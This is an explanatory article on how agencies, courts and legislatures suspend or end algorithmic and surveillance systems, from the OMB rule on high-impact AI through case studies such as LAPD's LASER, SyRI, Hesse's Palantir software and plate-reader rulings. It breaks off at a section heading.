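American federal agencies already have a duty to stop. It comes from memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025. OMB is the part of the White House that supervises how agencies spend and operate.

The duty covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services, among other things. OMB presumes that a long list of uses is high-impact, including detecting benefit fraud. The law enforcement uses on the list include crime forecasts, risk assessments of individuals, facial recognition and the tracking of private vehicles over time in public spaces. That last use seems to describe the Border Patrol's search for suspicious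 journeys.

Agencies must test such a system before they deploy it, assess its impact and monitor it afterwards. They must also train the people who operate it and give people affected by a decision a chance to have a human review it. They had until 3 April 2026 to document all this. If a use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". This requirement applies to the AI functionality, so an agency could switch off the software that analyses journeys and keep the cameras and the database.

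The OMB memorandum describes both a suspension and a shutdown, without using those terms. An agency needs a plan for taking a poorly performing system out of use until it complies. If the agency can't reduce the risks properly, it must stop using the system. The memorandum sets no error rate for either step and refers only to performance at "an appropriate level".

An agency can avoid stopping a system in several ways. It can decide that the system's output is not a principal basis for the decision, but it must explain this in writing to its chief AI officer. A pilot is also exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified it, although the agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable.

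The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". An agency that relies heavily on a system will find the second ground easier to argue. The officer cannot delegate the waiver power, must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and must recertify it every year. The agency must also publish a summary.

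Other systems fall outside the duty. OMB excludes national security systems and exempts intelligence agencies from the risk practices. Its definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so an agency could rank suspects with a simple points table without having to apply any of these safeguards.

The memorandum also gives the public no rights, so a driver whom the Border Patrol wrongly stops cannot use it to demand that the agency stop using the system. OMB and the chief AI officers are responsible for enforcing it. OMB's stated purpose in the same document is to speed up the adoption of AI, and the first task it gives those officers is to promote AI adoption.

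### From a doubt to a decision

A rule that says "stop if the system is unsafe" does not get anybody to stop it. In practice a decision needs four things:

- a trigger, meaning an event that puts the question in front of somebody, such as an audit, a rising error rate, a data breach or an unexpectedly large bill;
- a named decider, who has the authority to halt the system;
- a threshold, meaning a result, fixed beforehand, that is bad enough to require a halt;
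- a record of what the agency measured, what it decided and why.

Without a trigger, a system can run for years because nobody has a reason to ask whether it should. Without a named decider, staff who notice a fault may have nobody to tell, or may each assume that someone else is dealing with it. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer and former congressional chief of staff, makes this point in FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* and argues that, before deploying a system, agencies should designate officials with the power to suspend it. Having two would-be deciders is also a problem, as in Chicago, where the mayor and council disagreed over ending the ShotSpotter gunshot detection system.

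The threshold is the part that agencies most often leave out, and without it a decider can treat the same finding as a reason to stop the system or to keep it running. When alerts are few, a threshold can also give the wrong result by chance. Suppose a police force promises to suspend its cameras after any month in which more than 5% of alerts are wrong, and it gets 40 alerts a month. Three wrong alerts in a month would then trigger a suspension. If the true error rate is 2%, well within the limit, chance alone will produce three or more wrong alerts in about one month in 22, which gives a 43% chance of at least one needless suspension in a year. If the true rate is 10%, twice the limit, the system will still pass in about 22% of months. A small force would do better to count errors over a longer period, or to treat one serious error, such as an armed stop of the wrong person, as enough to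 suspend the cameras.

An error threshold for stopping a system works only if someone records the errors. Court records describe police in Reno forbidding a report on a wrongful arrest. A force that does this could set any limit and never reach it.

### LASER and PredPol in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) ended two predictive systems within about a year of each other. The same audit had examined both, so the case shows how much a chief's decision can depend on something other than the evidence.

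Operation LASER began in 2011 and had spread to 16 of the department's 21 areas by 2018. One part of the program directed patrols to zones with a history of gun crime, and another, the Chronic Offender Program, ranked people. In the original version, analysts gave a person five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, a past arrest with a handgun, and a violent crime on their record. Each "quality police contact" in the previous two years added one point. Each area was supposed to list its 12 highest scorers and assign officers to follow up on them. This design created a feedback loop, because police contact raised a person's score and a high score led to more police contact.

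PredPol was a commercial product that predicted where vehicle crime would happen over the next 12 hours and marked those places with small boxes on a map. It used no information about individuals.

A public meeting on 24 July 2018 prompted the department's review. There, the Police Commission, the civilian board that oversees the LAPD, heard from the police, the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California and a local campaign group, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition. In August the commission ordered an audit, and the department suspended the Chronic Offender Program while revising it.

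*Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies*, the audit published in March 2019 by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, described a programme that hardly followed its own rules. Five of the eight areas the auditors visited chose people on informal referrals from officers, and two did not use the points at all. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had a score of zero. Among people whose entries included a detailed breakdown of the points, 44% had no more than one arrest for a violent crime.

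The records were too poor to show how the programme had affected anyone. Staff marked a person as active or inactive with a tick-box that stored no dates, so the auditors often could not tell who had been on the list or for how long. The auditors also could not determine whether LASER was the reason for the officers' actions in about half of the entries describing them.

The patrol figures were no better. The department measured its effort by the hours police cars spent in each zone, but three zones contained police buildings, and cars parked there may have contributed as much as a third of the total. Between 2017 and 2018, violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones and 4% outside them, a difference too small to prove much. For PredPol, one tracking system recorded officers spending 3,877 hours in the marked boxes in the Devonshire area, while another recorded 901. In January 2019, about 74%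 of visits to a box lasted less than a minute, so officers were probably just driving past on most of them.

Chief Michel Moore replied to the commission in a five-page memo (Police Magazine, 2019). The memo cancelled the Chronic Offender Program. Moore's stated reason, according to Audacy's *LAPD to End of Controversial Data Collection Program*, was that the department would not use programmes that fail to produce results. Commission members questioned the strategy again at a meeting on 9 April 2019. The next day, Moore and other leaders ended all of Operation LASER (Los Angeles Times, *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders*, 2019).

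Moore's stated reason went further than the audit. The inspector general had found that no one could tell whether LASER reduced crime, not that it had failed to do so. He had found the same about PredPol, which the department kept. When the audit came out, Moore said he believed data-driven strategies improve policing, according to CBS News. In October 2019, he announced changes to PredPol and again defended the need for location-based strategies, the Los Angeles Times (2019) reported.

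Because there was no threshold, the same uncertainty could justify ending one system and keeping the other. The department probably treated them differently because LASER put named people on a list, which made it much harder to defend in public. The most disputed part of LASER had also been off for eight months, so ending the program changed little about the department's daily work.

The department used PredPol until April 2020, when Moore said that it could not afford the software during the pandemic because it would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. A year earlier, the inspector general had recorded that the company was supplying it free. Cost may well have been the real reason by then, but the decision did not settle whether PredPol worked, which the audit had left open. Ending a system only to save money also gives a department no reason to refuse it once funding returns.

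### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The Chicago police ended their Strategic Subject List more quietly. The list, often called the heat list, used arrest and victimisation records to estimate a person's risk of being involved in a shooting, as either shooter or victim. Later versions scored several hundred thousand people from 0 to 500.

In a 2016 study of the 2013 pilot, RAND Corporation researchers found that the 426 people on the list were no more or less likely than a comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The list had not protected the people on it, and officers may have been using it to look for suspects. The police responded that they had since replaced the version RAND studied. That may have been true, but an agency that updates its model often enough can say the same about any evaluation. The scores stayed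 in use for three more years.

The department took the models out of service on 1 November 2019 without publicizing the decision. Many Chicagoans learned of it only in January 2020, when the city's inspector general published an advisory on the models. He reported unreliable scores, poorly trained officers and weak control over who could see the results. The models could also count arrests against people even when no conviction had followed.

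When an agency stops a system without announcing it, the people on its list have no chance to ask what happened to their scores. Other agencies also have no precedent to consult when a supplier offers them something similar. The Los Angeles decision had faults, but anyone can read the audit and compare it with what the chief said.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam stopped its system at an earlier stage than either American city, before it was in routine use. The system, Smart Check, was a machine-learning model that scored welfare applications and flagged those to investigate. *MIT Technology Review*, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* reconstructed the project in 2025 with the city's cooperation.

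The city had set out to build a fair model. It trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics of applicants and leaving out obvious sources of discrimination such as nationality and gender. The first version was still more likely to wrongly flag people from migrant backgrounds. The developers then changed how much weight each past case had in the training data, which reduced the disparity in tests.

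In 2023 the city ran the corrected model on real applications for three months, alongside its usual process. The results differed from the tests in three important ways. Bias returned in the other direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It sent more applicants for investigation than the caseworkers did, although the city had hoped to reduce the number. It was also no better than the caseworkers at finding the applications that needed a closer look.

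Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for welfare, had supported the project but ended it after the city had spent roughly half a million euros. His stated reasons matched the pilot's measurements.

The city had all or nearly all the elements of a decision to stop. The end of the pilot triggered the decision, one politician had to make it, and the city kept enough records for journalists to check its work. It may not have had a numerical limit, but it had the best substitute, a comparison between the model and the people it was supposed to help. Los Angeles never had such a comparison for LASER as a whole.

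Stopping was also easier for the city because caseworkers were still handling applications the old way, and nobody had to rebuild anything. Smart Check is therefore good evidence for testing on a small scale first, but weaker evidence that the same officials would have stopped a system after five years of daily use. It also shows a weakness in the American exemption for pilots. A pilot is the best time to find out that a model is unfair, but the untested model may wrongly flag real applicants.

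### The agency as judge of its own tool

The arguments for leaving the decision with the agency are that it knows more and can act faster. Officers and caseworkers see errors long before a court or council does, while outsiders mostly hear of the ones that reach the press. Agency staff are also best placed to know what else a halt would disrupt. And an agency can act on a suspicion. The LAPD suspended its list of chronic offenders within weeks of the July meeting, while the audit took until the following March. If the department had needed a finding or a vote first, officers would have kept knocking on doors for another seven months.

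But an agency that judges its own tool has already told its funders and the politicians who oversee it that the tool was worth having. Justice & Security Strategies, for example, helped design LASER, evaluated it as the research partner, and received about $413,000 of the roughly $900,000 in recorded spending. Its report credited LASER with cutting homicides in the pilot area from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. The department then expanded the programme across the city between 2015 and 2018, and the inspector general knew of no further study. A single area's homicide count can change a lot from year to year, and an evaluator with no stake would have had more reason to check whether the fall lasted. PredPol had a better study, a controlled trial that reported a 7.4% reduction in crime, but two of the company's founders co-wrote it.

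The agency also gets whatever benefit a system brings, while wrongly flagged drivers or claimants bear most of the harm. This can affect even honest managers, because they will hear about a burglary that an alert helped solve but may never hear about a stop that should not have happened.

These arguments apply to different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Speed and inside knowledge are reasons to let an agency, and perhaps even fairly junior officials, halt a system on its own authority. The conflict of interest is a reason to distrust an agency's decision to keep a system running or to restart it. In Los Angeles, for example, the police department could suspend the Chronic Offender Program by itself, but its revised version needed the Police Commission's approval, which the commission had not given by the time the chief cancelled the programme. Minnesota's rule on plate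 readers is stricter still, because a state official decides whether to restart them.

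## How courts halt a system, limit it or let it run

A police chief who believes in a system has little reason to suspend it, so people who object to it often go to court. A judge can overrule the agency, but only if somebody brings a case that raises a question of law. Judges rarely use this power to shut down a whole system. They more often set a deadline, restrict one use or throw out the evidence from a single search, and sometimes they find nothing unlawful.

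### From a complaint to an order

A person who sues normally has to show that the system has affected them or probably will. This is difficult when the software works out of sight, since drivers may never find out that an officer has looked up their past journeys. Some countries relax the rule. Dutch law lets an organisation sue to protect the interests it was founded to defend, and German law lets people challenge a surveillance statute before they know whether the police have used it on them. In the United States, a defendant who wants a court to exclude evidence must show that the police violated the defendant's own rights.

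The claimant must then identify a legal rule that the agency broke. Proof that a system is inaccurate or wastes money does not win a case by itself. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the High Court judgment on live facial recognition in London, the judges stressed that they were not giving a view on the technology's merits.

Courts in Europe often apply Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A government may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law" and only where this is necessary for an aim such as preventing crime. The first test requires published rules clear enough to prevent officials from using a power on a whim. The second requires proportionality, which means that the benefit must justify the intrusion. A claimant can argue either point alone, and judges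 will usually consider only what the claimant has raised.

If a claimant wins, the court can set aside the statute behind the system, suspend the system, forbid a particular use, exclude evidence from a trial or award damages. Alain Vizcay Osorio is seeking damages from the Kentucky detective who relied on a false face match.

Few courts check whether an agency obeys their orders. Judges have no staff to inspect police control rooms, so the winning side, a data protection regulator or a later defendant usually has to notice a breach and take it back to court.

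### The Hague: removing the legal basis

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. Local and national agencies could pool their records on the residents of a neighbourhood, including work, tax, housing, debt and benefit records. The software compared the pooled data with a risk model and flagged people for investigation. A statute had authorised the system since 2014.

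A coalition of civil rights groups, joined by the trade union federation FNV, sued the state, and the District Court of The Hague ruled in their favour on 5 February 2020. The judges accepted that the government had a legitimate interest in fighting fraud and could use new technology to do so, but objected that nobody outside the government could check the system. The state had kept the risk model secret, arguing that people who knew what it looked for could change their behaviour to avoid detection. The judges therefore could not establish exactly how SyRI worked, and a resident could not dispute a score. The agencies also had no duty to tell people that SyRI had flagged them.

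The government had used SyRI only in poorer neighbourhoods. The judges saw a risk that the model would link poverty or a migrant background with fraud, and they could not rule this out without access to the model. They did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone.

The judges held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and declared that the relevant provisions had no binding effect. Dutch judges may not test an act of parliament against the Dutch constitution, but they can set one aside if it conflicts with a human rights treaty. Without those provisions, the agencies could not legally run SyRI in any neighbourhood, even with a better model. The ministry stopped using it, and in April 2020 the government announced that it would not appeal.

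An agency that keeps its model secret usually has an advantage in court, because claimants cannot prove that a model is unfair if they cannot see it. The Hague judges instead treated the secrecy as a reason to rule against the state. They struck at a particular piece of legislation and did not rule out pooling records, so parliament remained free to authorise a similar system with better safeguards.

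### Hesse and Hamburg: a deadline for the legislature

Police in the German state of Hesse use hessenDATA, software from the American company Palantir that searches several police databases at once and shows links between people, places and events. Hamburg had passed a law similar to Hesse's but was not yet using such a system. A group of journalists, lawyers and activists challenged both laws before the Federal Constitutional Court, with support from the Society for Civil Rights, a Berlin organisation that brings test cases.

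The court ruled on 16 February 2023. German constitutional law recognises a right to informational self-determination, meaning that people can in principle decide how others use data about them. The judges reasoned that police interfere with this right when they collect a record and again when they combine it with others, because the combination can reveal things that no single record did. The seriousness of the second interference depends on how much data the police analyse, where the data came from and how powerful the software is. A legislature can allow far-reaching analysis if police must first have evidence of a specific danger to something as important as a person's life. It can also allow analysis on weaker grounds if it strictly limits the data and the methods. The provisions in Hesse and Hamburg that let police analyse data to prevent serious crimes met neither condition.

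Although the two laws had much the same fault, the judges declared only Hamburg's provision void at once. They let Hesse's remain in force until the state parliament replaced it, or until 30 September 2023 at the latest, because police there were already using the software thousands of times a year.

In the meantime, Hesse's police had to meet the court's conditions. They needed specific facts suggesting that somebody had committed a particularly serious crime and that similar crimes would follow. They had to explain in their own words why the case met this test and why the data would help. They also had to leave out information from the most intrusive methods, including phone taps, bugged homes and undercover officers.

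Hesse passed a new provision in the summer of 2023, before the court's deadline, so the software stayed in use. The deadline worked like a sunset clause. If the state parliament had done nothing, the power would have lapsed without another court order or proof of a breach. The interim conditions were harder to enforce because the police themselves wrote the required explanations.

Comparing the two outcomes could lead an agency to conclude that it should start using a system early. Hesse's police had relied on an unconstitutional provision for years and could keep using it for another seven and a half months, while Hamburg, which had waited, lost its provision immediately. The judges treated the two states differently because a sudden halt would have disrupted investigations in Hesse but not in Hamburg. Israel's Supreme Court likewise gave its government time to legislate when it ruled on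 phone tracking in 2020. If courts regularly give more time to systems already in use, the best time to challenge a system is before the agency starts using it.

### Buenos Aires: off until the city meets conditions

In April 2019 the city of Buenos Aires began using live facial recognition to look for people on Argentina's national list of about 40,000 fugitives. That July, police arrested Guillermo Ibarrola and held him for six days over a robbery by another man with the same name. Somebody had entered Ibarrola's identity number in the other man's record, so, as in Plymouth, the system worked as designed but used a wrong entry. The city stopped using the system in March 2020, when the pandemic led most people to wear masks.

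The Argentine Observatory of Computer Law (ODIA) challenged the system through an *amparo*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. In April 2022, Judge Roberto Gallardo suspended the system while the case continued. Records from the national identity registry indicated that the city had requested biometric data millions of times, far more often than checking a list of 40,000 fugitives would require.

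Another judge, Elena Liberatori, decided the case in September 2022. She found that the city had started using the system without the oversight its own law required, including a working commission in the city legislature, and without first assessing the effect on people's rights. An appeal court upheld the main points of her ruling in April 2023. Before the system could restart, the oversight bodies had to be working and experts had to test whether the software treated people differently based on their personal characteristics.

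The appeal court in Buenos Aires set no date for the system's return, so it stays off until the conditions are met. The city therefore has a reason to cooperate with the tests, and its opponents do not have to win a new case every time it delays. In Hesse, by contrast, the police would have lost their power if the legislature had missed the deadline. The Buenos Aires arrangement is weaker if nobody defines in advance what test result would count as a failure, as happened in Los Angeles.

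Gallardo's suspension also had little immediate effect on the city, because the system had already been off for two years. The case is better evidence that a court can prevent a restart than that it would have halted cameras that police relied on every day.

### Oklahoma: excluding the evidence

Judge Sara Hill's remedy in the Oklahoma plate reader case took away only the benefit of one search. Tulsa County deputy Freddie Alaniz was parked beside a highway when a vehicle with California plates drove past. Hill found that he followed it for no apparent reason other than the plates. According to KGOU's *Oklahoma federal judge rules deputy's unwarranted Flock camera searches violated Fourth Amendment* (2026), he searched for the plate in two databases, Flock and VehicleManager, and got more than 50 records of the car's whereabouts over about a month.

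He then stopped the driver, Melisa Kyle, for following another car too closely and signalling too late. He asked about her trip, compared her answers with the records, and gave her a warning. When she refused to let him search the car, he detained her until a police dog arrived, and officers found the drugs. Hill held that the stop was lawful but the database search and the longer detention were not.

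Under the American exclusionary rule, prosecutors generally cannot use evidence that police obtained through an unconstitutional search. The rule also covers evidence the police found as a result of that search, which lawyers call the "fruit of the poisonous tree". The exclusion therefore covered everything the police had gathered after Alaniz began the database search. The rule is meant to deter unlawful searches by making their results useless in court.

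The legal dispute is over whether looking up a car's past movements counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Most judges have said it does not, relying on *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which police followed a suspect with a hidden radio beeper. The Supreme Court held that a driver on public roads has no reasonable expectation that the journey will stay private. But in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court required a warrant for a phone's location history because a long record of someone's movements reveals much more than any one journey.

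In June 2026, a Supreme Court majority went further in *Chatrie*, finding that the Fourth Amendment also limits police searches of past phone locations held by technology companies. Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence* that Hill cited that decision repeatedly.

A plate database falls between the beeper and the phone. It records a car only where it passes a camera, while a phone leaves an almost continuous trail. In June 2025, Judge J. Philip Calabrese of the US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio considered a similar request to exclude evidence in *United States of America v. Lawrence Sturdivant*. He called the question "close and difficult" but decided that the plate readers in his case differed too much from the phone records in *Carpenter*. *N.D.Ohio*, a case note, summarizes his view as "can't (yet)".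 On that reasoning, the same search could become unconstitutional once there are enough cameras, even if the law and the software stay the same.

Nearly every court to consider the question so far has disagreed with Hill, including three other federal courts in Oklahoma, according to Constantin (2026), *US judge rules a police Flock search was unconstitutional mass surveillance*. Hill's ruling covers only the kind of search that Alaniz made. It does not prevent police from scanning a passing plate and comparing it with a watchlist, according to Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment*.

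Excluding evidence is a weak way to control a system used at this scale. TechRadar's *Flock's network is a form of 'indiscriminate mass surveillance,' judge rules* cites an estimate by the news site 404 Media that police make more than 100,000 warrantless searches a month in Flock's systems. A motion to exclude evidence is possible only when a search leads to a prosecution, so the rule does nothing for an innocent driver whose movements an officer looks up out of curiosity. The people it helps are often guilty. A judge who applies it may have to let a drug trafficker go, which gives courts a reason to define an unlawful search narrowly.

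In September 2024, Oklahoma state legislator Tom Gann announced that a state court had suppressed evidence from license plate readers (Oklahoma House of Representatives, *Gann Highlights Suppression of License Plate Scanner Evidence by State Court*, 2024). Gann argued that state law prohibited the cameras altogether and expected many more such rulings, but Alaniz was still able to make his search in 2026.

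### San Jose: a warrant rule for every search

In November 2025, the immigrant advocacy group SIREN and the Council on American-Islamic Relations, both nonprofits, sued San Jose, California, over its roughly 500 plate readers. Unlike Kyle, they did not have to wait for a prosecution to bring their challenge. They sought a rule covering every driver that would require police to get a warrant before searching the readers' records, but they did not ask the court to shut the system down.

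Judge Jeffrey El-Hajj dismissed the case in October 2026. According to a San José Spotlight article carried by myMotherLode, he relied on a 2024 decision in which a California appeal court allowed video from San Diego's streetlight cameras as evidence in a murder case. That court reasoned that people know cameras may film them on city streets. El-Hajj rejected the argument that the sheer number of cameras made San Jose's network more invasive.

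El-Hajj and Hill disagree about whether quantity matters. El-Hajj saw no reason why 500 cameras should not record many journeys if one camera may record one, while Hill considered a month of journeys to be a different kind of information. Hill seems closer to the Supreme Court's recent reasoning. Somebody who sees a car outside a clinic every Tuesday may learn that the driver is having treatment, which a single sighting is unlikely to show. The two rulings do not formally conflict, because El-Hajj applied the California constitution and Hill the federal one, and neither decision binds the other's court. In *As Federal Court Rules ALPRs are Mass Surveillance, EFF Gets Disappointing Ruling*, Nishar and Crocker (2026), writing for the organisation that represents the nonprofits, say it will appeal. A separate challenge is going through federal court.

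San Jose's council had by then shortened how long the city keeps plate records, a protection for drivers that the court refused to consider necessary. The March 2026 change, from a year to 30 days, cut the history available to any officer by more than 90%, whether or not the search leads to a trial. Officers can still search about as much history as Alaniz retrieved in Oklahoma.

### London: a refusal to intervene

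On 23 February 2024, live facial recognition near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to an image of his brother on the Metropolitan Police's watchlist. Officers doubted they had the right person but still questioned Thompson, made him prove who he was and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, brought a claim against the force that May. The force accepted that both were entitled to sue, although the system had misidentified only Thompson.

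The case had some effect before any judge ruled on it. The force asked for a pause while it reviewed its policy, and published a new one on 11 September 2024. It also paid Thompson a settlement, and the claimants withdrew their challenge to the old policy. Big Brother Watch's *The fight against facial recognition isn't over* credits the legal action with narrowing the watchlists, which could previously include "associates" of other people on them. The lawsuit may have shaped the new policy, but it did not prompt the review, which the force had decided to hold ten weeks before the claim began, as Holgate and Farbey record.

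The claimants then challenged the new policy only on the ground that it left officers too much discretion over where to put the cameras. They accepted that the police had the power to use live facial recognition and did not argue that its use was disproportionate. They had a precedent in *Bridges* (2020), in which the Court of Appeal found facial recognition by South Wales Police unlawful because the force's rules did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where the cameras could go. The court also rejected an argument about proportionality.

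London's new policy was much more detailed than the one in *Bridges*. It allows live facial recognition in three situations: at hotspots for crime or missing persons, in security operations at events and important infrastructure, and where police have specific intelligence that a wanted person will be at a location. A crime hotspot is a small area where the crime rate, or its rate of increase, is in the top quarter for the local police district. Senior officers must authorise each deployment and refuse any that would be disproportionate.

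Martin Utley, a professor of operational research engaged by the claimants, calculated that the hotspot rule would still let police put cameras in 85% of London's area, or 62% in a later calculation. The rule is about the worst quarter, but the permitted area is larger partly because police may also place cameras within about 300 metres of a hotspot. The judges refused to admit his reports. The legal test is whether an official's power is in practice "dependent on the will of those who apply it", and a very broad power can still follow clear rules. The judges dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026.

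The court's reading of the law is hard to fault, but it meant that the court never considered whether scanning millions of faces is worth the arrests it leads to, which is the objection most people would have. Page (2026) notes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered. For example, the force's records suggested that it had used identical watchlists of more than 10,000 names at different places, which would weaken the link between the people sought and the location. The judges said they could not rule on this because of how the claimants had prepared their case. They also called the argument about racial discrimination "faintly asserted".

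Even if the claimants had won, the force might have been able to keep using the cameras. Its fallback argument relied on the Senior Courts Act 1981, which requires judges to refuse a remedy if the outcome for the claimants would very probably have been much the same without the unlawful conduct. The judges did not need to decide whether this rule applied.

Thompson has said he will appeal. The force's commissioner, Mark Rowley, called the ruling a victory for public safety and said the court had found the force's use of the technology lawful, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. His summary is broader than the ruling, because the judges examined the written policy and left open how officers apply it. Two months later the force announced plans to extend its use of live facial recognition, according to Digital Journal's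 *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026). An unsuccessful challenge can therefore leave opponents worse off, because the agency can cite the ruling when it asks for more cameras.

### The NSA alert list: a court that supervises

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court authorises certain surveillance by intelligence agencies in advance and can change the terms when it renews an authorisation. From 2006 it allowed the National Security Agency (NSA) to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed which numbers had been in contact and when, but not what the callers said.

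The NSA compared each day's new records with an alert list of phone numbers, and analysts looked more closely at any matches. Under the court's orders, the agency could search the records only for numbers that it had reasonable grounds to link to terrorism. In January 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the alert list did not follow this rule. Only 1,935 of its 17,835 numbers had gone through the required approval, although the NSA had been telling the court for more than two years that all of them had been approved.

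The agency explained that some staff had thought the rule applied only to records already in its archive, not to new ones as they came in. It also admitted that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system. Judge Reggie Walton was not satisfied, and wrote in an order of 2 March 2009 that a critical part of the safeguards "has never functioned effectively".

The NSA had already switched off the alert list in January. Walton let the agency keep collecting phone records, which the government considered vital to national security, but he took away its authority to decide which numbers analysts could search for. The agency had to get the court's approval for each number unless a life was in immediate danger. It also had to review the whole system and report the results. The court restored that authority in September 2009, after the review.

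This court had a means of enforcement that the others lacked, because its authorisations expired about every 90 days and the NSA had to return regularly to account for itself. But the court had repeatedly renewed them on the basis of a false description. Only the government's lawyers appeared before it, and since the programme was secret, nobody else could dispute what they said. The judges learned of the alert list from the government. The Buenos Aires case, by contrast, had an opponent looking for faults and another agency's records to check the city's account against.

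### Why courts often stop short of a shutdown

Judges are supposed to decide whether an agency has broken the law. Whether a system is worth having is for the agency and a council or parliament to decide, so a judge should not shut down a lawful system because it performs badly. Holgate and Farbey wrote that they would not rewrite the police's policy or tell the force how to use its cameras.

The remedy also has to fit what went wrong. Alaniz's mistake was a single search without a warrant, so Hill excluded the evidence from that search. In SyRI, the fault was in the statute that every use depended on, so the whole system lost its legal basis. Claimants also influence the remedy by what they ask for. Neither the San Jose nonprofits nor the London claimants argued that plate readers or facial recognition were unlawful in every form, and judges rarely grant more than the winning side requests.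 Lawyers often choose a modest claim because it is easier to win.

Judges also worry about the effects of a sudden halt. They cannot easily tell which investigations depend on a system, and they hear about the danger of stopping it mostly from the agency that wants to keep it. The German and American judges both compromised by letting the systems continue under tighter rules. This protects people from the worst uses sooner than a long argument about a shutdown would. But the protection depends on the agency following the rules, usually with nobody from the court watching, and that is harder to check than whether a system is off.

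The table lists what each court did and what happened to the system itself.

| Case | Remedy | Did the system go off? | For how long? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI, The Hague, 2020 | Court set aside the legislation | Yes | Permanently under that legislation |
| Hesse, 2023 | Provision stayed in force under conditions, with a deadline | No | Police could use the old provision for up to seven and a half months |
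| Hamburg, 2023 | Provision void at once | It was not yet in use | Until a valid new law |
| Buenos Aires, 2022–2023 | Suspension until the city meets conditions | It had been off since March 2020, and the court kept it off | No end date |
| Oklahoma, October 2026 | Evidence excluded from one prosecution | No | Not applicable |
| San Jose, October 2026 | None; case dismissed | No | Not applicable |
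| London, April 2026 | None; claim dismissed | No | Not applicable |
| NSA alert list, 2009 | Court approval for each number searched | The NSA switched off the alert list itself; collection continued | Court approval lasted from March to September 2009 |

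## How legislatures and city councils grant and withdraw permission

Unlike a court, a parliament or city council can stop a lawful system because it costs too much, solves too few crimes or frightens the people it should protect. But opponents need a majority, and a larger one if a mayor can veto the result. Sometimes they win the vote, but someone else has the legal authority to decide.

### Four levers and their defaults

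Elected bodies have four main ways to stop a surveillance system. They often do nothing, because members disagree or have more urgent business, so what happens to the system when they don't act matters a great deal.

| Lever | How it stops a system | If the body does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval with periodic review | Members refuse approval or later withdraw it | A new system cannot start, but an approved one usually keeps running |
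| Budget | Members remove the money for the contract | The system usually stays in the budget |
| Sunset clause | The authorisation ends on a set date | The system loses its authorisation |
| Ban | Members pass a law against the use | The system keeps running, or stays off if a ban is already in force |

Prior approval is strongest before a police agency has bought anything, because the agency then needs a majority and delay hurts it. Once the agency has approval, its opponents usually need a majority to withdraw that approval. A council can avoid this by adding a sunset clause, which makes each approval expire unless members renew it.

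A budget favours existing systems because the mayor or city manager normally includes current contracts when drafting it. Cutting the funding does not withdraw the authorisation, so the police can keep using any cameras that a grant or donor pays for. If a grant ends, the system stops unless somebody finds other funding.

A sunset clause forces supporters to argue their case again. By then they have some experience of the system and perhaps an independent evaluation, but they also have equipment in place and staff used to it. A ban binds later mayors and police chiefs until a majority repeals it, and it can cover every supplier's version of a technology.

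### San Diego: approval before use

San Diego switched off a network of streetlight cameras in 2020, and in August 2022 its council passed an ordinance on surveillance technology. The ordinance required the police and other city departments to go through a public review and get the council's approval before adopting a new tool. Departments had one year to hold community meetings and win approval for the tools they already had, after which they would have to stop using any the council had not approved, according to KPBS's *San Diego City Council extends deadline for approval of city's surveillance technology*.

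Under that deadline, the departments stood to lose if they did nothing. They identified hundreds of items for review, but by the summer of 2023 they had brought none of them to the council. Some items, such as software that tracks residents' complaints, were hardly surveillance. Council members feared that essential services would stop if they kept the deadline. Mayor Todd Gloria asked them to abolish it, privacy groups proposed extending it by three years, and the council voted unanimously to move it to September 2026. The same amendments narrowed the definition of surveillance technology.

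The council had little choice by then, but this is how a strict default can fail. A threat to switch everything off works only if politicians are willing to carry it out, and this one covered so many tools that no politician was willing to. If the ordinance had set separate deadlines, starting with cameras, the council could have kept pressure on the police without endangering the complaints software.

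San Diego police needed the city council's approval before starting a new streetlight surveillance network. The city's Privacy Advisory Board, which advises the council on surveillance, recommended against it in June 2023. Axios' *San Diego approves smart streetlight cameras* reports that in August the council voted 7–2 to approve cameras on 500 streetlights and 6–3 to approve license plate readers on the same poles. Councilmember Vivian Moreno voted for the cameras but against the plate readers because she was concerned that immigration authorities could get the data.

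Members of the majority argued that the city had followed its new rules and that the rules were working. Their argument defended the procedure but did not answer the board's objection that the council did not know enough about the technology. The ordinance let members overrule the board without first finding out more.

### The renewal of December 2025

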